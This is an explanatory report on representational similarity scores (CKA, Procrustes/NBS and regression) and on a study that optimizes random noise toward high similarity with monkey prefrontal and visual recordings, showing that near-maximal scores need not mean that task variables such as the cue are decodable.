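# Direct gradient optimization of CKA, Procrustes and regression similarity scores

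## What the similarity scores measure

A representational similarity score measures how similarly two neural systems respond to the same inputs, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. Either system may be a brain area, whose activity researchers record with electrodes, or a layer of an artificial neural network, whose activity they can read exactly. Neuroscientists use the scores to judge which networks resemble the brain, and machine-learning researchers use them to compare networks with each other.

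Many of these scores are differentiable, so one can calculate how a small change in any one response would change the score. One can then start from arbitrary data and repeatedly adjust it to raise the score. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) started from random noise and optimized its similarity to monkey recordings. They found that some scores come close to their maximum while the data still lack information that the monkeys needed for their task.

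### Responses as a table

One of the recordings comes from *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, 2013), in which two trained macaques judged a field of moving colored dots. The dots drifted mostly left or mostly right, and were mostly red or mostly green. A cue indicated which feature to judge on each trial, and the monkey answered with an eye movement to one of two targets. The experimenters recorded neurons in and around the frontal eye field, a part of prefrontal cortex that helps select eye movements. The task variables are the four things relevant to the task that change from trial to trial: the motion, the color, the cue (also called the context) and the animal's choice.

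An activation matrix holds such data as a table, with one row per stimulus (or per stimulus and moment) and one column per neuron. For the dots task, Cloos and colleagues averaged the responses over repeated trials of 72 conditions and divided 750 milliseconds of viewing into 15 time bins, giving 1,080 rows. They reduced the 727 neurons to 448 columns that keep 99 percent of the variance. Before any comparison, the table is centered by subtracting each column's mean from that column. This removes a neuron's baseline firing rate, so only its variation across rows counts.

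The condensing step uses principal components (PCs). The first PC is the weighted combination of neurons along which the responses vary most, and each later PC is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to all earlier ones. The PCs of a centered table $X$ are the eigenvectors of $X^\top X$, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is proportional to the variance along its PC. A few PCs usually account for most of the variance.

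Individual principal components (PCs) need not correspond to single task variables. In the dots recordings, a single neuron typically responds to several task variables at once. Mante and colleagues found that the directions that best separate choice, motion, color and context also each draw on several PCs. Part of the variance reflects only the passage of time, which is common to all conditions and unrelated to what the monkey must decide. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) fitted linear dynamical models to these recordings in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*. The best fits needed 13 to 18 dimensions, although four suffice to describe the task.

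To test whether a table contains a task variable, such as the cue, researchers try to decode it with a linear classifier. The classifier takes a weighted sum of the columns and guesses the cue from whether the sum is high or low. Researchers then count how often it is right on rows that were not used to fit it. With two equally frequent cues, guessing gives 50 percent. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) explain in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* that the readout is linear because the next brain region or layer can easily use whatever a weighted sum can extract. On this view, decoding accuracy is an imperfect proxy for function.

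### CKA and Procrustes

Let $X$ be the reference table and $Y$ the table compared with it, both centered and with matching rows. Subtracting one from the other would be pointless because their columns have no common order and may differ in number. For example, neuron 5 in a monkey doesn't correspond to column 5 of a network.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing networks, gets around this by comparing stimuli instead of neurons. The matrix $XX^\top$ has an entry for every pair of rows, the dot product of the two response patterns, which is large when the system responds strongly and alike to both stimuli. $YY^\top$ does the same for the other system. Linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between these two matrices, treated as long vectors:

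$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle XX^\top,\,YY^\top\rangle}{\|XX^\top\|_F\,\|YY^\top\|_F}=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|XX^\top\|_F\,\|YY^\top\|_F}$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The second form of the numerator is the sum of the squared covariances between each neuron in $X$ and each neuron in $Y$. The same quantity therefore measures both how well the similarities between stimuli in one system match those in the other and how strongly the neurons of the two systems covary.

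The Procrustes approach keeps the neurons and looks for the best way to line them up. It rotates $Y$ (reflections allowed) until it correlates with $X$ as well as it can:

$$\mathrm{NBS}(X,Y)=\max_{Q^\top Q=I}\frac{\langle X,\,YQ\rangle}{\|X\|_F\,\|Y\|_F}=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_*}{\sqrt{\|XX^\top\|_*\,\|YY^\top\|_*}}$$

The nuclear norm $\|\cdot\|_*$, the sum of a matrix's singular values, appears because the best rotation has an explicit solution. The singular value decomposition is $X^\top Y = USV^\top$, with the singular values $s_i$ on the diagonal of $S$. The numerator is then the trace of $S\,V^\top QU$. Since $V^\top QU$ is itself a rotation, none of its diagonal entries can exceed 1, so the trace is at most $\sum_i s_i$, and $Q=VU^\top$ attains this maximum. If one table has fewer columns than the other, adding columns of zeros makes their widths equal.

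NBS stands for normalized Bures similarity, and the name comes from elsewhere. It began as a comparison of the stimulus-by-stimulus matrices $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$, with no rotation in it, built on a quantity called fidelity that physicists use to tell quantum states apart. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023), in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*, proved that the two constructions give the same number: NBS is the cosine of the angle that remains between $X$ and $Y$ after the best rotation. The angular Procrustes score is that angle, rescaled so that 1 is a perfect match and 0 is a right angle:

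$$\text{Angular Procrustes score}=1-\frac{2}{\pi}\arccos\big(\mathrm{NBS}(X,Y)\big)$$

Angular CKA does the same to CKA:

$$\text{Angular CKA score}=1-\frac{2}{\pi}\arccos\big(\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)\big)$$

Taking the arccosine yields a true distance. In *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021) wanted to cluster thousands of networks, and clustering goes wrong if A can be close to B, and B to C, while A and C are far apart. An angle rules this out because it obeys the triangle inequality, which one minus the correlation can violate. With one minus the best-rotation correlation as the distance, they found violations for about 10 percent of the network pairs they sampled from one layer of a large collection, and for 17 of 1,128 pairs of mouse brain regions.

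Taking the arccosine never changes which of two candidates scores higher, so NBS and the angular Procrustes score rank candidates identically. It does change the spacing between scores, so a score of 0.9 means little unless the reader knows which scale it is on. The arccosine is steep near a perfect match, and a pair at NBS 0.95 has an angular score of only about 0.80.

CKA and NBS, the Procrustes similarity score, combine the singular values $s_i$ of $X^\top Y$ differently. CKA uses the sum of their squares, $\sum_i s_i^2$, while NBS uses their sum, $\sum_i s_i$ (*Contravariance Theory*, 2026). In simulations with random matrices, Harvey and colleagues saw the two scores differ by a factor of two or three for the same pair.

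### Regression

The third family predicts $X$ from $Y$. One fits every column of the reference as a weighted sum of $Y$'s columns, with the weights in a matrix $B$, and reports the share of variance that the fit captures:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\min_B\|X-YB\|_F^2}{\|X\|_F^2}$$

Since $B$ can be any matrix, the fit can stretch a faint direction in $Y$ by any amount, so $Y$ affects the score only through the set of patterns its columns can combine to form. The plain score can therefore be high even when $Y$ is unrelated to the target. A table of pure noise with the dimensions of the dots data, 448 columns and 1,080 rows, would capture roughly 40 percent of any target's variance on average, because its columns span 448 of the 1,080 available dimensions. If $Y$ has as many independent columns as rows, the fit is perfect whatever values $Y$ contains.

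The two usual remedies are ridge regression and cross-validation. Ridge regression adds a penalty $\lambda\|B\|_F^2$ when fitting the weights $B$, which discourages the large weights that low-variance directions require. Cross-validation fits $B$ on some rows and computes $R^2$ on others. "Regression score" can mean any combination of these, which behave differently enough that they are best treated as separate scores.

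Predicting $X$ from $Y$ generally gives a different regression score than predicting $Y$ from $X$, whereas CKA and NBS do not depend on the order. To illustrate this and the differences in scale, suppose that $X$ has two PCs with 90 and 10 percent of its variance, and that $Y$ copies the first exactly and lacks the second.

| Score | Value in the example | Changes that leave it the same |
|---|---|---|
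| Linear CKA | 0.994 | Rotation or uniform scaling of either table |
| Angular CKA | 0.930 | Same as linear CKA |
| NBS | 0.949 | Rotation or uniform scaling of either table |
| Angular Procrustes | 0.795 | Same as NBS |
| Plain regression, $X$ from $Y$ | 0.900 | Any invertible linear map of $Y$; rotation or uniform scaling of $X$ |
| Plain regression, $Y$ from $X$ | 1.000 | The same, with $X$ and $Y$ exchanged |

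If the missing 10 percent held the cue, no decoder could recover it from $Y$.

### What a score should disregard

The last column of the table lists each score's invariances. "Rotation" there includes reflection and any reordering of the neurons, and centering has already removed constant shifts. Invertible linear maps are a much broader class because they can also stretch or shrink different directions by any nonzero factor.

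Researchers disagree about which invariance a similarity index should have. The argument for invariance to any invertible linear map is that a network's next layer could undo the map by adjusting its weights, so the map doesn't change what the network does. Kornblith and colleagues answered that it does change how the network learns, because gradient descent picks up high-variance directions first. They also pointed out that networks trained from different random starts develop similar large principal components, so the scale of a direction is consistent across networks. An index that ignores scale gives the same score to two networks that share only their large components as to two that share only their small ones. They therefore deliberately made CKA depend on variance, which works well when the small components are mostly noise but can miss a task variable encoded in them.

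A geometric score might still track decoding. Rotating or shifting a table does not affect a linear decoder with an intercept and a standard weight penalty, and these are also the changes that leave CKA and Procrustes unchanged. Harvey and colleagues (2024) made the link exact. They considered a random target, with one number per stimulus, and the best linear readouts of it from $X$ and from $Y$ under a penalty on the size of the weights. Linear CKA is the agreement between the two readouts, averaged over all such targets and normalized. They also showed that a small Procrustes distance guarantees that the two sets of readouts are close on average. The converse holds only for data with a low participation ratio, $(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$, which is an effective number of dimensions. This ratio is about 1.2 for the two-PC example.

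A high average over all possible targets is only weak evidence that the two systems match on any one of them, though. The cue in the dots task is a single target, and the systems' readouts of it can differ even when their readouts of nearly everything else match. The penalty makes the evidence weaker still, because it shrinks readouts from low-variance directions, so they add little to the average.

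### From measuring to maximizing

The most visible use of these scores is to rank models of the brain. Brain-Score, a public benchmark, includes a test built on the responses of 168 recording sites in macaque inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, to 3,200 object images. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) describes the test as a tenfold cross-validated regression that predicts each site's responses from the model. The score is the median correlation across sites divided by a noise ceiling of 0.82, which is the correlation between two halves of the recorded trials. These rankings depend on the choice of score. Cloos and colleagues trained recurrent networks of three architectures, each with three nonlinearities, on two versions of the dots task and compared them with the matching recordings. Different networks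 ranked as most like the brain under different scores, and the scores even gave conflicting results on whether the networks beat simple baselines made from the recordings.

In machine learning, researchers use the scores to match layers across networks and to track how representations change with training, width or depth. The raw score can be misleading here too. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) shows that, for a fixed number of stimuli, widening the layers pushes the estimated CKA toward 1 regardless of the true alignment. A third use is to include the score in the training objective. In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned vision networks to resemble neural recordings from monkeys, hoping to make the networks behave more like humans.

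All three uses assume that a high score means two systems represent the same things. But Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) note in their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that networks with the same outputs may have dissimilar representations, and that seemingly similar representations can yield different outputs. A narrower question is whether optimizing a representation only for a high score also makes it encode the task information.

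Comparing existing systems cannot show whether a high score requires task variables to be encoded. A monkey and a network that both perform the dots task must each keep track of the cue. If they also get a high CKA, the score may have little to do with the cue, since training on the task would have put it in both anyway. Direct optimization instead starts from random noise and changes it only to raise the score, so a task variable will appear in the data only if encoding it raises the score or if it shares directions with something else that does. A variable that adds very little to the score can stay missing until the very end of the optimization.

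An optimizer can also exploit features of a formula that nobody would notice when measuring. For example, the strength $\lambda$ of the ridge penalty is fixed in advance, so multiplying $Y$ by a large constant lets the weights shrink in proportion and makes the penalty negligible. Nobody would choose units that made two recordings differ in this way, but an optimizer can change the scale of $Y$ freely. Because an optimizer can reach such unusual cases, a high-scoring table without the cue is only a counterexample. It proves that a high score does not guarantee the cue, but it does not show how often networks trained in the ordinary way score high without the cue.

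## Setting up the optimization

The procedure uses a reference dataset $X$, such as the dots recordings, and a synthetic dataset $Y$ of the same shape. Cloos and colleagues fill $Y$ with independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so it starts out unrelated to $X$. They compute the similarity score and its derivative with respect to every entry of $Y$, nudge all the entries in the direction that raises the score, and repeat until the score reaches a fixed threshold near 1. Since $Y$ has as many columns as $X$, it could in principle become an exact copy of $X$.

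Adam, a standard optimizer for training neural networks, sets the size of each nudge. It keeps a running average of each entry's gradient and divides it by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, so entries with small gradients move about as fast as entries with large ones. The route from noise to a high score therefore depends partly on Adam. Cloos and colleagues list this as a limitation, because their method cannot fully separate the score's behavior from the optimizer's.

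### What one step does

Software can differentiate the scores automatically, but for CKA and NBS the gradient is short enough to write out. Let $K=XX^\top$ and $L=YY^\top$ be the two stimulus-by-stimulus matrices. For linear CKA,

$$\nabla_Y\,\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{2}{\|K\|_F\|L\|_F}\left(K-\frac{\langle K,L\rangle}{\|L\|_F^2}\,L\right)Y$$

The first term multiplies $Y$ by $K$, which amplifies the patterns across stimuli along which $X$ varies most. The second term subtracts a multiple of what $Y$ already contains. The two terms cancel when $L$ is proportional to $K$.

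For NBS, let $Q$ be the rotation that best lines up $Y$ with $X$, and $s$ the sum of the singular values of $X^\top Y$. Then

$$\nabla_Y\,\mathrm{NBS}=\frac{1}{\|X\|_F\|Y\|_F}\left(XQ^\top-\frac{s}{\|Y\|_F^2}\,Y\right)$$

Here $XQ^\top$ is the reference turned to face the current $Y$, so each step pulls $Y$ toward a rotated copy of the whole reference.

Taking the arccosine multiplies the gradient by a positive number, which doesn't change its direction. Adam mostly cancels this factor, so optimizing angular CKA should move $Y$ along nearly the same path as optimizing CKA, and angular Procrustes along nearly the same path as NBS, although the score values for the same tables differ. The factor grows without limit as the similarity approaches 1, which is a practical reason to stop slightly below 1.

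Computing the gradient of NBS can be numerically unstable. According to the documentation of PyTorch, the software library Cloos and colleagues use, gradients that pass through singular vectors become unstable when two singular values are nearly equal, while gradients of the singular values alone are always stable. With hundreds of singular values, some are likely to be close together. NBS uses only their sum, so a program can avoid this instability by not differentiating through $Q$. The gradient is still correct because $Q$ is already optimal, so a small change in it has no first-order effect on the score.

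The same shortcut works for plain regression, where the weights $B$ minimize the error that the score measures. It fails with a ridge penalty or held-out rows, because $B$ then minimizes something else, and a change in $Y$ affects the score partly by changing $B$. Cloos and colleagues differentiate through the regression solver, PyTorch's *torch.linalg.lstsq*. On a GPU, this routine has only one method, which assumes that the columns of $Y$ are linearly independent. Gaussian noise with fewer columns than rows meets that condition, but $Y$ may come close to violating it if the optimizer concentrates its variance in a few directions. For such matrices, PyTorch recommends slower methods that run only on a CPU.

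### What to record along the way

As the score rises, Cloos and colleagues take two further measurements of $Y$, neither of which feeds back into the optimization.

The first is decoding accuracy. They fit a logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, with stratified fivefold cross-validation. They divide the rows into five parts with the same mix of classes, fit on four, test on the fifth, and rotate through all five. For recordings with a time course, they fit a separate classifier in each time bin and average the accuracies. In the two dots tasks, they reduce every task variable to two values, so decoding accuracy for noise starts near 50 percent.

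One time bin of the Mante data has 72 rows and 448 columns. With so many more columns than rows, a linear classifier can perfectly separate the rows it was fitted on even if the data are pure noise, so only accuracy on held-out rows is informative. Each test fold has 14 or 15 rows, so one misclassified row lowers that fold's accuracy by about 7 percentage points. Averaging over folds and time bins reduces this variability.

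The second measurement shows which parts of the reference $Y$ has picked up. For each PC $v_i$ of $X$, they calculate how well a weighted sum of $Y$'s columns predicts $X$ along that direction:

$$R^2_{\mathrm{PC}_i}=1-\frac{\|(X-\hat X)v_i\|^2}{\|Xv_i\|^2},\qquad \hat X=Y\hat B,\qquad \hat B=\arg\min_B\|X-YB\|_F^2$$

The denominator of $R^2_{\mathrm{PC}_i}$ is the variance of PC $i$ alone, so a PC with a thousandth of the total variance is measured on the same 0-to-1 scale as the largest. The fit has no penalty and no held-out rows, whichever score the optimizer is raising. Cloos and colleagues summarize each curve by the score at which $R^2_{\mathrm{PC}_i}$ is halfway between its initial and maximum values, which they call the PC threshold.

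### Five sets of monkey recordings

Two of the five reference datasets come from the dots task. Mante and colleagues recorded most of their neurons in separate sessions, so their table combines responses that did not occur at the same time. In *Cortical information flow during flexible sensorimotor decisions*, Siegel, Buschman and Miller (2015) recorded from six cortical regions at once while monkeys reported the color or motion of a stimulus. Cloos and colleagues use the recordings from the frontal eye field (FEF), averaged over trials of the same condition, and reduce the 1,220 neurons to the 278 PCs that explain 99 percent of the variance. In an earlier conference version of their study, they used visual area V4 instead, so the "Siegel 2015" results in the two versions come from different brain areas.

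The other three datasets involve simpler tasks. Hatsopoulos and colleagues (2007) recorded from primary motor cortex (M1) while monkeys reached from a central point toward one of eight targets. Majaj and colleagues (2015) recorded responses in inferior temporal cortex (IT) to images of objects from eight categories, and the Brain-Score test uses this dataset. Freeman and colleagues (2013) recorded from the first two visual areas, V1 and V2, while showing textures and, for comparison, noise images. The variables to decode are, respectively, the direction of the reach, the object category, and whether the image was a texture.

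| Dataset | Area | Task | Time bins × conditions or trials × columns | Rows after flattening | Plain $R^2$ of pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mante 2013 | Prefrontal cortex | Judge color or motion of dots | 15 × 72 × 448 | 1,080 | 0.42 |
| Siegel 2015 | FEF | Judge color or motion of dots | 11 × 42 × 278 | 462 | 0.60 |
| Hatsopoulos 2007 | M1 | Reach to one of eight targets | 10 × 391 × 141 | 3,910 | 0.04 |
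| Majaj 2015 | IT | View objects | 3,200 × 168 (averaged over time) | 3,200 | 0.05 |
| Freeman 2013 | V1 and V2 | View textures and noise images | 2 × 135 × 205 | 270 | 0.76 |

### Pure noise with a score of 0.60

The last column of the table gives the score that $Y$ should have before the first step if the score uses regression with no penalty and no held-out rows. These values were calculated for this report from the matrix sizes and are not results from Cloos and colleagues.

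The reasoning is the same as for the rough figure of 40 percent for the dots data: noise captures variance in proportion to the dimensions its columns span. In a table with $n$ rows and $p$ columns, centering leaves $n-1$ dimensions, so whatever $X$ contains,

$$\mathbb{E}[R^2]=\frac{p}{n-1}$$

The regression score for noise is $278/461\approx0.60$ on Siegel 2015, $205/269\approx0.76$ on Freeman 2013, and $168/3{,}199\approx0.05$ on Majaj 2015. A plain regression score of 0.60 is therefore no evidence of similarity in the Siegel data, while in the Majaj data it would mean that $Y$ had captured more than half of the variance that noise misses. An optimizer that reaches 0.80 on the Siegel data has covered only half the distance from noise to a perfect score. Decoding accuracy starts at chance in both datasets because the classifiers are tested on held-out rows.

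The fit to each PC starts from the same baseline, because the argument applies to any fixed direction of $X$. If a PC's fit reaches 1, its threshold is about 0.80 for Siegel 2015 and 0.53 for Majaj 2015. Cloos and colleagues measure from the initial value, which prevents noise from counting as a captured component.

The same noise scores low on CKA. A similar calculation gives a starting value of about $\sqrt{\gamma p/((n-1)(n+p))}$, where $\gamma$ is the participation ratio of $X$. With the Siegel dimensions and an illustrative participation ratio of 10, this is 0.09. So two optimization curves can start at very different values on the horizontal axis even when both runs start from identical noise.

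### Penalty, held-out rows and time

Cross-validation removes the advantage that noise gets from having many columns, but without a penalty on the weights it overcorrects. In the Freeman data, training on four fifths of the rows means fitting 205 weights per neuron to 216 rows. Noise then fits about 95 percent of the variance in those rows, but its expected $R^2$ on the remaining rows is around −20. For Siegel 2015 it is about −3, and for Majaj 2015 only slightly below zero. A ridge penalty keeps the weights small and prevents most of this overfitting.

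Cloos and colleagues use a penalty of $\lambda=100$ by default and vary it in an appendix, where some values allow scores near 1 without the full task information. The effect of a given $\lambda$ depends on the dataset. Standard ridge regression shrinks the contribution of a direction of $Y$ with singular value $\sigma$ by the fraction $\lambda/(\sigma^2+\lambda)$. For Gaussian noise the size of the Siegel dataset, $\lambda=100$ shrinks the strongest directions by about 6 percent and the weakest by about 80 percent. For noise the size of the Majaj dataset, it shrinks every direction by 2 to 5 percent. These percentages apply only at the start, because the optimizer can enlarge $Y$. The printed formula has $\|B\|_F$ where ridge regression normally has its square, so it is worth checking the penalty in the code before repeating the experiment.

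Choosing what to hold out is less straightforward when the data have a time course. Responses to the same condition in neighboring 50-millisecond bins tend to be alike, so a random split of rows puts near-duplicates on both sides. Holding out whole conditions is a harder test because the weights must generalize to combinations of motion, color and cue that they were not fitted on. Cloos and colleagues describe their cross-validation as testing generalization across conditions, but they also state that they split the data after merging time and condition into one list of rows, which doesn't necessarily hold out whole conditions. If the Mante rows are ordered by time and not shuffled, each fifth of the list contains three consecutive time bins of all 72 conditions, so the split tests generalization across time.

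Either way, cross-validation protects less here than it does in ordinary model comparison. The held-out rows aren't used to fit $B$, but they are used to compute the score, so the optimizer adjusts $Y$ in those rows too. Cross-validation then requires only that one set of weights work for both the fitting rows and the held-out rows.

Merging time and condition makes it harder for noise to score well under regression. A single time bin of the Siegel data has 42 rows and 278 columns, so any noise would fit it perfectly. Stacking 11 bins lowers the baseline from 1 to 0.60. But changes over time that are common to all conditions then count as variance to be matched. Cloos and colleagues score a version of the recordings in which every condition has the same average time course, to gauge how much these shared changes contribute when they compare trained networks with recordings. They call it a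 strong baseline, although it contains no information about the cue, the stimulus or the choice.

### Biased and debiased CKA

The CKA formula that Cloos and colleagues optimize is the simplest of several estimators, and statisticians call it biased. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, compared a random table of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with other random tables that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. Biased CKA rose with the number of columns, although the tables were unrelated. For $N$ rows and $P_1$ and $P_2$ columns, they give the approximation

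$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{P_1P_2}{\sqrt{\big(P_1^2+(N+1)P_1\big)\big(P_2^2+(N+1)P_2\big)}}$$

which goes from 0.07 to 0.71 over that range.

The cause is the diagonal of the stimulus-by-stimulus matrices. Each diagonal entry is the dot product of a response pattern with itself, which is positive in every system. In wide random tables the diagonal dwarfs the other entries, so both matrices look like multiples of the identity matrix and therefore like each other. Debiased CKA sets the diagonals to zero. It replaces the numerator of CKA, and the matching terms in the denominator, with

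$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)=\frac{1}{m(m-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L)+\frac{\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\mathbf 1\;\mathbf 1^\top\tilde L\mathbf 1}{(m-1)(m-2)}-\frac{2}{m-2}\,\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf 1\right]$$

where $m$ is the number of rows, $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ are the matrices without their diagonals, and $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, is a general measure of statistical dependence, and the last two terms do the work of centering. The resulting score can be negative.

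The difference between biased and debiased CKA matters for brain data. When Murphy and colleagues compared two vision networks with human brain scans and magnetic recordings, shuffling the images barely lowered biased CKA for the scans and did not change it for the magnetic recordings. Debiased CKA was zero for shuffled and random data. With the images in the right order, it was slightly positive for the scans but still showed no similarity for the magnetic recordings. They recommend running shuffled and random controls alongside any CKA score.

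Debiasing has a weakness of its own, which Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, trace to the recording of only a few neurons. On average, debiased CKA comes out too low by a factor of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{Q_a}{Q_a+\gamma_a-1}\cdot\frac{Q_b}{Q_b+\gamma_b-1}}$$

where $Q_a$ and $Q_b$ are the numbers of neurons sampled from the two populations and $\gamma_a$ and $\gamma_b$ their participation ratios. For two perfectly aligned populations with 300 equally strong dimensions and 200 sampled neurons each, the estimate would be about 0.40 instead of 1. Chun and colleagues built an estimator that also leaves out terms in which one neuron meets itself, and it recovered the true value in their simulations.

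These corrections estimate what the score would be with all the stimuli and all the neurons. In direct optimization, $Y$ isn't sampled from a larger set of columns. The bias is also small at the start if $X$ has a few dominant PCs. By the approximation above, two tables of noise with the Siegel dimensions would have a CKA of about 0.38, compared with 0.09 for noise against a reference with a participation ratio of 10. Biased CKA is thus a defensible choice for studying which properties of $Y$ raise the score. The choice does affect comparisons with published scores, because different estimators can give different values for the same data.

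### A dozen scores named CKA

Papers often don't make clear which estimator they used. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (Cloos, Yang and Cueva, 2024) addresses this with similarity-repository, a software package that collects about 100 measures from 14 existing packages behind a common interface. Five code repositories required 12 different names for CKA alone.

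The name of each CKA measure has three parts. The first is the kernel, the rule for comparing two stimuli. It is either the dot product or a radial basis function, which decays with the distance between the response patterns at a rate the user must choose. The second part is the HSIC estimator, which can be the biased one, the debiased one or a third that uses only the entries below the diagonal. The third part specifies whether the output is the plain score or its arccosine. Cloos and colleagues optimize "cka-kernel_linear-hsic_gretton-score", which uses the dot product, the biased estimator introduced by Arthur Gretton and colleagues, and the plain score.

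To check that the names were specific enough, Cloos and colleagues generated 100 pairs of tables with 40 rows and 20 columns, each a random table and a copy with added noise. They ran every implementation on every pair and measured how much scores with the same name disagreed. Scores with the same full name agreed, but dropping any one of the name's three parts grouped together scores that disagreed. Implementations labeled only "CKA" gave widely varying scores for the same two tables.

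Some variants convert easily into others, for example by taking an arccosine. But Cloos and colleagues know of no simple way to obtain the debiased score by changing only the inputs or outputs of a biased implementation. Several variants also did not fall on a single curve when plotted against each other across many pairs, so one score cannot be calculated from the other alone.

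## Checking whether high-scoring data carry the task variables

As the optimizer raises a score, Cloos and colleagues repeatedly test whether a linear classifier can decode a task variable from the synthetic dataset $Y$. They plot decoding accuracy against the score for six measures: CKA, angular CKA, NBS, angular Procrustes, plain regression, and cross-validated ridge regression with $\lambda=100$. Each curve begins near chance, when $Y$ is still noise. A horizontal line shows how accurately the same kind of classifier decodes the variable from the recordings. If a high score guaranteed that $Y$ encodes the variable as well as the recordings do, every curve would reach this line by the time its score approached 1.

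In the two dots tasks, the task variable is the cue. Chance accuracy is 50 percent for the cue and for telling textures from noise images, and 12.5 percent for eight reach directions or eight object categories.

### The 90 percent mark

On each curve, Cloos and colleagues mark the score at which task variables can be decoded from $Y$ almost as well as from the recordings. The text defines this as the score at which a decoder can extract 90 percent of the task-relevant information in the neural data, but the figure caption defines it as the score at which decoding accuracy reaches "90% midway between chance level and" the accuracy for the recordings.

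"Midway" normally means 50 percent, so the caption is ambiguous. The likeliest meaning is 90 percent of the way from the chance level $c$ to the recordings' accuracy $a_X$:

$$a_{90}=c+0.9\,(a_X-c)$$

If a classifier decodes the cue from the recordings with 90 percent accuracy, the threshold is 86 percent, which is 90 percent of the way from chance (50 percent) to the recordings' accuracy. The paper's wording would also allow measuring information in bits, which would put the threshold at about 88 percent, a negligible difference. The midpoint between chance and the recordings' accuracy would be 70 percent, and $Y$ would pass it at a much lower similarity score.

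### Thresholds for the same cue

On the Mante data, the score at which $Y$ reaches the 90 percent mark ranges from less than 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. Cloos and colleagues report that an angular Procrustes score above 0.5 may be good enough for the Mante data, but that the Siegel data require more than 0.8. They give thresholds only for these two datasets, and they conclude on their project page that there is no absolute answer to what counts as a good score.

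The thresholds differ between measures partly because the measures have different scales and starting points. The angular Procrustes score is a rescaled NBS, and optimizing either should take $Y$ along nearly the same path, so a threshold of 0.5 on the angular score should appear near 0.71 on NBS. Plain regression gives pure noise a score of about 0.42 on the Mante data, so its threshold could hardly be lower.

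Units cannot explain why the score required on the same measure is higher for one dataset than for another. The gap between 0.5 and 0.8 is also larger than it looks. After the best rotation and rescaling of $Y$, a fraction $1-\mathrm{NBS}^2$ of $X$'s variance remains unmatched, which gives the following conversions.

| Angular Procrustes score | Angle between the tables | NBS | Variance left unmatched |
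|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45° | 0.71 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 18° | 0.95 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 9° | 0.99 | 2% |

On the Mante data, the cue becomes readable from $Y$ when $Y$ still misses about half of the variance, whereas on the Siegel data $Y$ must first match roughly nine tenths of it. The time windows may contribute to this difference. The Siegel window opens when the dots appear, while the Mante window opens 100 milliseconds later. Neurons often respond strongly to the appearance of a stimulus, and a response common to all conditions adds variance to match without adding information about the cue. Cloos and colleagues do not test this explanation.

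### Scores near 1 without the cue

The clearest failures also come from the Siegel data. Even as CKA and plain regression scores approach 1 there, decoding the cue from $Y$ is still not nearly as accurate as decoding it from the recordings. A model could therefore have a nearly perfect CKA score with these recordings and still lack much of the information about which feature the monkey had to judge.

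These failures can occur only when the score is below 1. If CKA or NBS is exactly 1, $Y$ is a rotated and rescaled copy of $X$. If plain regression gives exactly 1, every column of $X$ is a weighted sum of $Y$'s columns. In both cases, any linear readout that works on $X$ has an equivalent that works on $Y$. The optimizer stops at a threshold slightly below 1, so the missing information about the cue must contribute less to the score than the small gap between that threshold and 1.

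In the shorter conference version, which uses the V4 recordings, Cloos and colleagues compare CKA with angular Procrustes at a score of 0.9. All four task variables were harder to decode from $Y$ than from the recordings with CKA, but $Y$ encoded them as well as the recordings did with angular Procrustes. Both measures run from 0 to 1, as Cloos and colleagues note, but the same score can be stricter on one than on the other. A CKA of 0.9 is equivalent to an angular CKA of 0.71, and an angular CKA of 0.9 requires a CKA of 0.988. The comparison at 0.9 therefore exaggerates CKA's disadvantage. The later result is stronger because it optimizes CKA almost to its maximum, where a change of units can no longer explain the missing cue.

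### Choice, motion and color

The main comparison uses only the cue. In an appendix, Cloos and colleagues separately decode the monkey's choice, the direction of motion, the color and the cue. They do this for both dots tasks, under angular Procrustes, CKA and cross-validated ridge regression. Decoding several variables guards against a result that depends on one unusual variable.

The four variables are not equally good tests, though. In an idealized version of the task, the monkey always answers correctly and every combination of motion, color and cue is equally common. The choice then agrees with the motion on every trial where the monkey judges motion and on half of the trials where it judges color, so a classifier could predict the choice with 75 percent accuracy from a table that encodes only motion. Partial success at decoding the choice could therefore come entirely from the stimulus.

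No such shortcut exists for the cue in the idealized task, where a logistic regression given the motion, color and choice predicts the cue no better than chance. Reversing all three leaves the probability of each cue unchanged, so no weighted sum of them favors either cue. A rise in cue-decoding accuracy is therefore better evidence that $Y$ contains information specific to the cue.

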